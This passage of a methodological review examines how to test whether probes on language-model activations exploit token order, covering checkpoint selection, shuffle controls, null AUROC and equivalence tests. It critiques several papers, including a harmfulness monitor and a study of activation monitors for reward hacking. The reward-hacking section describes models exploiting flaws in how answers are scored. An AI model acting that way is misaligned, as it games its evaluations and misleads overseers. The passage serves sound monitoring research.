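When the probes were small neural networks and the only output was confidence, adding the routing signals falsely appeared to help in 308 of 600 tests. Each of these gains had paired bootstrap intervals above zero on both log loss and the Brier score, which measure error in the predicted probabilities. Linear probes showed no false gains.

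Liang and colleagues traced the problem to the rule for choosing which version of each network to keep. The software kept the version with the best validation accuracy, but the comparison used log loss. Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 each prediction falls, so it can peak before the probabilities are good. They trained every network for 100 passes through the data, then chose a version from the same run in two ways.

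| Version chosen by | Average pass chosen, outputs only | Average pass chosen, with routing | False gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 18 | 37 | 50 of 120 |
| Validation log loss | 56 | 42 | 0 of 120 |

Choosing by accuracy left the baseline undertrained. In a second implementation, the researchers replaced the routing signals with random noise and found false gains in 80 of 120 tests when they chose by accuracy, but in none when they chose by log loss. The bootstrap could not reveal the problem because it resampled the test examples without refitting the probes.

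AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the examples, so these error rates do not apply to it directly. But a sequence probe and its baseline can also train at different speeds, so both should use the same suitable rule for choosing which version to keep.

The corrected comparison no longer showed false gains, but it missed a weak real signal, worth about 0.005 nats, in all 40 simulated datasets to which the researchers added one. A permutation test that preserved the estimated relationship between routing and outputs detected the signal in 21 of those datasets.

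The same design could test an order gain. A researcher could fit an order-blind probe on half the texts, use its probabilities to draw new labels for the other half, and run the whole comparison on that relabeled half. The order of the positions then adds no information about the labels, so any order gain is false. Repeating this many times would show how often the procedure finds a false gain.

### How averaging shuffles can favour the control

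The audit also included a control that swapped routing signals between images with similar outputs. The researchers made 20 such shuffles and refitted the probe on each. In an early version of the analysis, they scored the average of the 20 sets of predictions, which gave the control an unfair advantage over the single probe trained on real routing.

Suppose two shuffled probes give a positive example probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8. Their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. The average prediction is 0.6, and its squared error is 0.16. For both squared error and log loss, the loss of the average prediction is never higher than the average of the individual losses.

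AUROC has no such guarantee, but averaging usually helps there too because it reduces noise. Suppose each shuffled probe has an AUROC of 0.70, and half of its within-class score variance is independent between shuffles. If scores are normally distributed, averaging the scores of 20 probes gives an AUROC of 0.765. A single probe trained on the real order with an AUROC of 0.74 would then seem worse than the shuffled control, although it beats a typical shuffled probe by 0.04.

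Liang and colleagues corrected the analysis by scoring each shuffle separately. Averaging can still help estimate how well an order-blind method could do, but the ordered probe should then be an average of the same number of fits.

In the corrected results, detections varied from one random shuffle to another. Among 176 combinations of model type, probe and output, one shuffle of the routing signals produced six detections and another produced four, with only two in common. In one combination, the matched control produced a detection in the first of its 20 shuffles and in none of the other 19.

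### When chance is not 0.5

The chance level of 0.5 for AUROC assumes that a score can separate positives from negatives only by detecting what the labels mark. In time series, a score that drifts can separate them without detecting anything. Suppose every run lasts 500 steps, the researcher labels all steps from 166 onwards as positive, and the score is the step number. The AUROC is 1.0 even if nothing happens at step 166.

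*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for detecting faults in reinforcement-learning agents, includes a check for this. The agent lands a simulated spacecraft, and a fault begins at step 166. The null runs have no fault, but the researchers label the steps as if there had been one. The AUROC on these runs measures how well a detector can do just because its score changes over time.

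They also calculate an adjusted score by subtracting this null AUROC from the original one and adding 0.5. They describe this as a diagnostic, and it can understate a real effect. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the null AUROC is 0.90 and the AUROC with faults is 0.95. The adjusted score is 0.55, but comparing faulty runs with clean runs at the same steps would give an AUROC of 0.64. The adjusted score is lower because AUROC has little room to rise when it is near 1.

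The main results therefore compare each score after a fault begins with scores from clean runs at the same steps, and the confidence intervals come from resampling whole runs. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, had a high original AUROC because its scores differed between the early and late parts of clean runs. In the same-step comparison, its average AUROC was 0.539, while the best detector averaged 0.874.

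For a probe on a language model, the equivalent null run uses texts without the event. The researcher copies event boundaries from other texts and labels the positions as if the event had occurred there. If the probe scores an AUROC of 0.60 on these texts, an AUROC of 0.62 on real events is weak evidence that the probe detects them.

### Searching many layers, offsets and windows

A researcher who tests 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Testing 20 offsets at eight layers gives 160 comparisons and about eight false positives. Choosing the best offset and layer on the test set also inflates the score, as does choosing the best single offset.

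The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons at the 0.05 level, each p-value has to be below 0.0025. The Holm correction is never stricter. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first that fails.

Both corrections can be too cautious when neighbouring layers and overlapping windows give similar results. A bootstrap of the largest gain takes this similarity into account:

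1. Draw whole conversations with replacement, and use the same draw for every layer, offset and window.
2. Calculate each gain on this draw and subtract the gain measured on the original test set, so that only the noise remains.
3. Divide each result by that gain's standard error and record the largest.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. An observed gain has to exceed the 95th percentile of these maximums, measured in standard errors.

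If the standard error is 0.018, a single one-sided test requires a gain of about 0.03. With 20 comparisons, the threshold rises to about 0.05 if they are independent and about 0.04 if their correlation is 0.8. The calculation has to include every setting the researcher tried, even those left out of the paper.

Correlated results can also be mistaken for independent confirmation. Zhang tested ways to choose the step at which an agent should try a different action after failing a task. Two of the methods each raised the success rate by 8.54 percentage points, with intervals corrected for seven comparisons. But they chose the same step in 23 of the 30 failures, so the second result adds little evidence to the first. Similar gains at adjacent layers also add little evidence to each other.

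Another option is to name one main comparison in advance and treat the rest as exploratory. The RAGTruth study names the BiGRU's advantage over logistic regression as its main comparison and does not correct its other tests, so the order gain is an exploratory result. With so few seeds, the two-sided p-value cannot go below 0.002, which means the order gain could not pass a Bonferroni correction for more than 25 comparisons.

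## Which pattern of results is evidence of temporal structure?

Each control rules out one explanation for a sequence probe's advantage, so a claim about order needs several controls. No standard protocol combines them, but the combination below draws on practices from several fields. Here, "shuffled version" means the same sequence probe retrained on shuffled windows.

| Result for the sequence probe | Claim it supports |
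|---|---|
| Ties the best single offset | One well-placed position is enough |
| Beats the best offset but ties the invariant baseline | Pooling several positions helps, in any order |
| Beats both but ties its shuffled version | The probe has more capacity or better tuning than the baselines |
| Beats all three but keeps its score on reversed windows | Adjacency or smoothness matters, but direction doesn't |
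| Beats all three, but only with the boundary in its original place | The event leaks into the window, or the signal is very brief |
| Beats all three, and the gain survives boundary jitter | Order matters, within the limits of the probe |

The fourth row needs a reversal that could have changed the score, such as reversing only the test windows.

The table does not cover some results. If the sequence probe beats its shuffled version but only matches the order-invariant baseline, the shuffled probe probably learned poorly, and there is no evidence that order information helps. If the sequence probe loses to every baseline, it may have overfitted, so the label could still depend on order.

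### Deciding what counts as a gain

To apply the table, a researcher has to define "beats" and "ties", starting by choosing the smallest gain of interest, δ, before seeing any test results. For a monitor, δ could be the smallest improvement that would justify the extra computation. For a claim about order, δ should at least exceed the false gains that the same procedure produces on relabelled data with no order information.

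The researcher then calculates a paired 90% interval for the difference between the sequence probe and each baseline. Each end of a 90% interval corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level.

- If the whole interval is above δ, the sequence probe beats the baseline.
- If the whole interval is between -δ and δ, the two probes tie.
- If the interval crosses δ, the comparison is undecided.

A claim about order requires the sequence probe to beat all three baselines: the best offset, the invariant baseline and the shuffled version. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and it needs no correction for making three comparisons. Suppose the claim is false because the true gain over the invariant baseline is no larger than δ. The comparison with that baseline then succeeds at most 5% of the time, and requiring the other two to succeed as well cannot raise the risk of a false claim.

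A correction for multiple comparisons would be necessary if passing one of the three comparisons were enough. If the comparisons were independent and every true gain were exactly δ, at least one would pass by chance 14% of the time. A researcher who searches many layers or windows for one that passes still needs a correction.

Requiring every comparison to succeed raises the chance of missing a real effect. If each of the three comparisons has an 80% chance of detecting a real gain and they are independent, all three succeed only 51% of the time. In practice, the chance that all three succeed is usually higher because they share a sequence probe and a test set.

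### Showing that there is no gain

Three claims in the table depend on a tie, which calls for an equivalence test. This test takes a meaningful difference as the null hypothesis and requires evidence against it. Donald Schuirmann described the usual version, two one-sided tests, in 1987. A non-significant difference isn't enough to establish a tie, because a small test set can make almost any difference non-significant.

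Equivalence tests need a lot of data. In the earlier example, with 50 positives and 450 negatives, the standard error of a paired difference was about 0.018. Showing equivalence with δ = 0.01 requires a standard error below 0.006, even if the measured difference is zero, which takes about nine times as many test examples.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared two ways of detecting 508 harmful responses that followed safe-looking reasoning, and the result was inconclusive. At a threshold that flagged 5% of safe responses, their probe's final score detected 38.4% of the harmful responses, and a classifier that used the whole curve of scores detected 42.1%. If the two rates are treated as independent, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about -1.4 to 8.8 points. The researchers say that the result is not evidence of an advantage. It also doesn't show that the two methods perform equally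 well, unless a difference of almost nine points is too small to matter.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A sequence probe has an AUROC of 0.78, and the researcher has set δ at 0.01.

| Baseline | AUROC | Gain of the sequence probe | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single offset | 0.740 | 0.040 | 0.020 to 0.060 | Beats |
| Invariant baseline | 0.770 | 0.010 | 0.000 to 0.020 | Undecided |
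| Shuffled version | 0.765 | 0.015 | 0.007 to 0.023 | Undecided |

The window helps, since the probe clearly beats the best single offset, by 0.04. But an order-blind probe achieves three quarters of that gain, and the evidence doesn't support a claim about order. It also doesn't show that pooling explains the whole gain, because the probe's advantage over the order-blind probe could be as large as 0.02.

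The interval for the shuffled version excludes zero, so that gain is significant by a conventional test, but it fails the rule because it could be smaller than 0.01. If the true gain is 0.015 and the error comes entirely from the test set, about 2.6 times as much test data would typically raise the lower end of the interval to 0.01. More data may not help with the invariant baseline, because if the true gain there is 0.010, no test set, however large, can reliably show that it exceeds 0.01.

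### Passing every control without comparing positions

A probe can satisfy the last row of the table by adding up separate readings from different offsets. Suppose a window covers offsets -8 to -1, and the classes differ by one standard deviation at offsets -6 and -2 but not elsewhere. With independent noise, the best single offset has an AUROC of 0.760 and the window average has 0.691. A linear sequence probe that reads both informative offsets scores 0.841.

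Retraining the linear probe on shuffled windows turns it into a mean probe, and its score drops to 0.691. On reversed test windows, the original probe reads only noise and scores 0.5. Moving the boundary one step earlier and retraining leaves the score at 0.841, because both informative offsets are still in the window.

This is a genuine order gain, since the probe needs each measurement's position. But nothing in the example builds up or causes anything else. The result supports the claim that the evidence is at particular positions in the window.

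An additional baseline fits a separate, possibly nonlinear function at each offset and adds the results. If a sequence probe beats this baseline, it is probably using a relation between positions, such as whether A and B are neighbours. A tie doesn't rule out a relation, because the additive baseline can also solve the A-before-B task.

### Probe trajectories over reasoning

Chrabąszcz and colleagues use 55 features to summarise their curve of probe scores over the prompt and the reasoning. A random forest uses these features to predict whether the response will be harmful or wrong. The baseline is the probe's last score, which is order-blind because it comes from a maximum over all tokens.

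An earlier draft of the paper reports training the random forest with three-fold cross-validation on the evaluation data, and describes the result as an upper bound. The current version reports training it on the training split of the probe's data, although one appendix still describes the old procedure.

This change reversed the result for mathematics. The draft reported gains of up to about 17 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. Under the new procedure, the trajectory features don't improve on the last score for any of the five Qwen and Llama models, and they do substantially worse on GSM8K. Gains remain only for the two Gemma models, on both mathematics datasets for the larger and on GSM8K for the smaller. The researchers attribute the reversal to the draft's procedure, which cross-validated on the evaluation set and took the best of three classifiers in each case.

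They also corrected the average-pooling baseline. In the draft, it performed near chance because of a rounding error, which made max pooling look essential. The two classes' scores were in the thousands and differed by about 1, but the number format could only represent values 8 to 16 apart. A surprisingly weak baseline is therefore worth checking before anyone interprets a gain over it.

For harmfulness, the current version covers 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. The trajectory classifier beats the last score in 89 of them, but the gain depends heavily on how good that score was.

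| AUROC of the last score | Combinations | Average gain, points | Significant gains | Significant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 34 | 21.7 | 30 | 0 |
| 70% to 80% | 29 | 6.8 | 22 | 0 |
| 80% or more | 49 | 0.0 | 17 | 14 |

This pattern is partly arithmetic, because if the trajectory classifier scored 80% everywhere, its gain would be 80 minus the baseline, which is largest where the baseline is weakest. The classifier does seem steadier, though. On Aegis, a dataset not used to train the main probes, it scored between 79% and 86% for all seven models, while the last score ranged from 31% to 87%.

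This steadiness may have little to do with order. The forest receives order-blind features, such as the mean and variance, separately for the prompt and the reasoning. It also learns from labels that record how the model behaved, which is what the test measures, while the probe's labels come from the source dataset.

A different order-blind probe can also close much of the gap to the trajectory classifier. For the Llama model on Aegis, the last score had an AUROC of 73.4% and the trajectory classifier 81.6%. Replacing max pooling with learned attention raised the probe's AUROC to 79.1%, about 2.5 points below the trajectory classifier. For Qwen3-14B, the same replacement lowered the AUROC from 72.5% to 47.1%, so the strongest order-blind baseline differs between models.

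The draft's main experiments and current appendices contain no shuffled or reversed trajectories. The evidence supports the claim that trajectory features make harmfulness detection more robust when the original probe transfers badly, but it doesn't yet show whether order contributes. A direct test would shuffle the scores within the prompt and within the reasoning, recalculate the features and retrain the forest. Comparing the original forest with one trained on the same labels using only order-blind features would give a second estimate of how much order contributes.

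### Sequences that run over layers as well as tokens

The sequence in *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) runs across both layers and tokens. A language model reads a question with a candidate answer, and the researchers record how much each layer changes each token's activation vector. They arrange these changes in layer order for the first token, then the second, and so on. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reads the whole sequence and predicts whether the answer is correct.

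The researchers compared the LSTM with an order-blind network, similar to Deep Sets, that processes each change separately and averages the results. They also restricted the LSTM to the last token or to the middle layer. The table shows average accuracy on eight datasets other than the training set, with Llama-3.1-8B as the language model.

| Training dataset | Full LSTM | Order-blind network | LSTM, last token only | LSTM, middle layer only |
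|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 79.3% | 73.2% | 73.7% | 70.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 76.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% | 70.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 76.8% | 72.7% | – | – |

The LSTM beats the order-blind network by 3.6 to 6.1 points on unfamiliar datasets. Damirchi and colleagues conclude that the signal depends on the order of the changes as well as on which changes occur. This gap is more direct evidence than a comparison with a single-layer probe, but there is another explanation for it.

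The layers always come in the same order, and each does a different job. The LSTM can use a change's position in the sequence to identify its layer, but the order-blind network can identify the layer only from the change itself. This difference could explain some or all of the gap between their results. A fairer baseline would attach the layer number to every change before averaging. Two separate shuffles would also help, one that rearranges the tokens but keeps each token's layers in order, and one that rearranges the layers within each token.

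The evidence for order across tokens is mixed. With ARC-Easy as the training set, the last token alone comes within 0.3 points of the full sequence. With ARC-Challenge, the full sequence is 5.6 points better. The last token is a fixed choice, so another single token might have done better.

The LSTM's average advantage over an ordinary linear probe is 8.8 points, but it falls to 4.2 without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The LSTM scored 96.9% on BoolQ after training on ARC-Challenge, but only 85.1% after training on BoolQ itself. A higher score from training on a different task is unusual and needs an explanation.

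The main experiments include no shuffled or reversed sequences and give no intervals for these differences. Boundary jitter doesn't apply, because the sequence covers the whole input and has no event boundary. The results support a gain over one order-blind baseline. This gain could come from order across tokens, order across layers or information about the layer.

### A measure that depends on neighbouring tokens

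Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, compute a score called StALT using a formula with no trained weights. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, they measure the distance between the two activation vectors at every layer. They average these distances across layers, giving more weight to layers that change the current token most, then average over the whole response.

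StALT hardly depends on the direction of the sequence. The distance between two consecutive vectors is the same in either order, so reversing the sequence would not change an unweighted average of these distances. It could change StALT slightly, because the layer weights come from the later token in each pair. A high score for StALT therefore supports, at most, a claim about adjacency.

Even adjacency may not be responsible. Suppose V is the variance of the activations within a response, added up over all their components, and ρ is the correlation between neighbouring vectors. The average squared distance between neighbours is then approximately

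2V(1 − ρ).

Shuffling changes ρ but not V. If V is 120 in correct responses and 100 in incorrect ones, and ρ is 0.5 in both, the average squared distances are 120 and 100. After a shuffle, ρ is close to zero and the averages rise to about 240 and 200. Both values double, so the measure still separates the two groups just as well. StALT averages distances instead of squared distances, but it has the same problem. Comparing each response's real value with its shuffled value would isolate the contribution of adjacency.

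Furuya and Tanimura compared StALT with several simpler measures, some of which ignore token order, such as the average change between layers. They found that StALT was competitive at predicting correct answers for reasoning models, especially in mathematics and science. It was weaker for ordinary models and for questions that depend more on knowledge.

Response length was also a competitive predictor of correctness, because these models tend to write less on problems they solve correctly. To check whether StALT just measured length, the researchers grouped one model's answers to a set of mathematics problems by length. StALT still predicted correctness within the groups. This is good evidence that length doesn't fully explain the result, and it supports the claim that StALT correlates with successful reasoning. Showing that the movement from token to token matters would also require the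 comparison with shuffled activations.

### Reward-hacking signals during generation

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, studied reward hacking, in which models exploit flaws in how their answers are scored. They fine-tuned one version of each model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained linear classifiers to tell the two versions' activations apart at each token.

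The monitor averages these token scores over the response or the reasoning, then over layers, so it is order-blind and has no sequence probe to compare with a shuffled version. The researchers tested it on versions fine-tuned on mixtures of the two kinds of data, which the monitor had not seen in training. Its decisions on direct answers largely agreed with GPT-4o's judgments, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) between 0.76 and 0.95. These results support pooling evidence from many tokens.

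Wilhelm and colleagues claim that the scores have a temporal structure that differs between models and holds across reasoning lengths. They base this on plots of the average score over the course of the reasoning. For the Llama model, the score starts high and gradually falls. For Qwen it rises towards the end, and for Falcon the shape depends on the share of reward-hacking data.

An average curve shows where the score is high, but not whether order helps to identify reward hacking. Even in a model that behaves well, the score could rise late in a response because the text there is different. Measuring the gap between the two versions of the model at the same positions would address this. The classifiers also label every token by the version that produced it, so a high score may indicate which fine-tuning the model received rather than reward hacking at that moment.

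The curves suggest a useful single-position test, which compares a monitor that reads only Qwen's last 64 reasoning tokens with one that averages over all of them. If the two perform equally well, a well-placed segment is enough for the monitor.

### Does the cause of a gain matter?

The cause of a gain may not matter to someone who runs a monitor. If a sequence probe catches more harmful responses on new data at the same false-alarm rate, it is a better monitor, whether the improvement comes from order, pooling or capacity. On this view, requiring a probe to pass every control could delay the use of a tool that already works.

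This argument is sound as long as the held-out test resembles real use. A test on windows aligned to known events often doesn't, because a live monitor has to score every position without advance information about when an event will begin. At a false alarm rate of 1% per window, 500 independent windows would produce at least one false alarm 99% of the time. Scores at neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but only a test on whole responses can measure it.

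The cause of a gain can also affect how much compute a probe needs and how reliable it is. In a simple implementation, Damirchi and colleagues' LSTM added 10.5 milliseconds to the language model's 64, although they expect an integrated version to add very little. An order-blind probe that performs equally well may need less compute. A gain that comes from a leaked boundary or a quirk of the test data will disappear once the probe is deployed, and the controls can reveal this beforehand.

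A claim about how a model computes depends on why the probe improved. A gain from pooling is evidence that information is spread over several positions. Only an order gain supports the claim that the order of the activations carries additional information, and even then the model may not use it. The probe receives all the positions in its window together and learns whichever comparison predicts the label, so it may compare evidence of two events that the language model left in its activations but never compared.

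Testing whether the model uses the order requires changing the activations while it runs. A researcher could swap the activations at two positions and check whether the model's later behaviour changes as the probe predicts. Because any disturbance might affect the output, a swap of similar size that leaves the probe's score unchanged would serve as a control. Damirchi and colleagues propose a related test for future work, intervening on individual components of the model and measuring the effect on the LSTM's score. This would identify which components produce the pattern the LSTM detects. Showing that the model relies on the pattern would also require measuring the effect on the model's answers.

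Furuya and Tanimura report that StALT changes systematically when they increase or reduce the reasoning a task requires. This strengthens the case that StALT tracks reasoning. But changing the task can alter both the activations and the answer, even if the movement between tokens does not help produce the answer.
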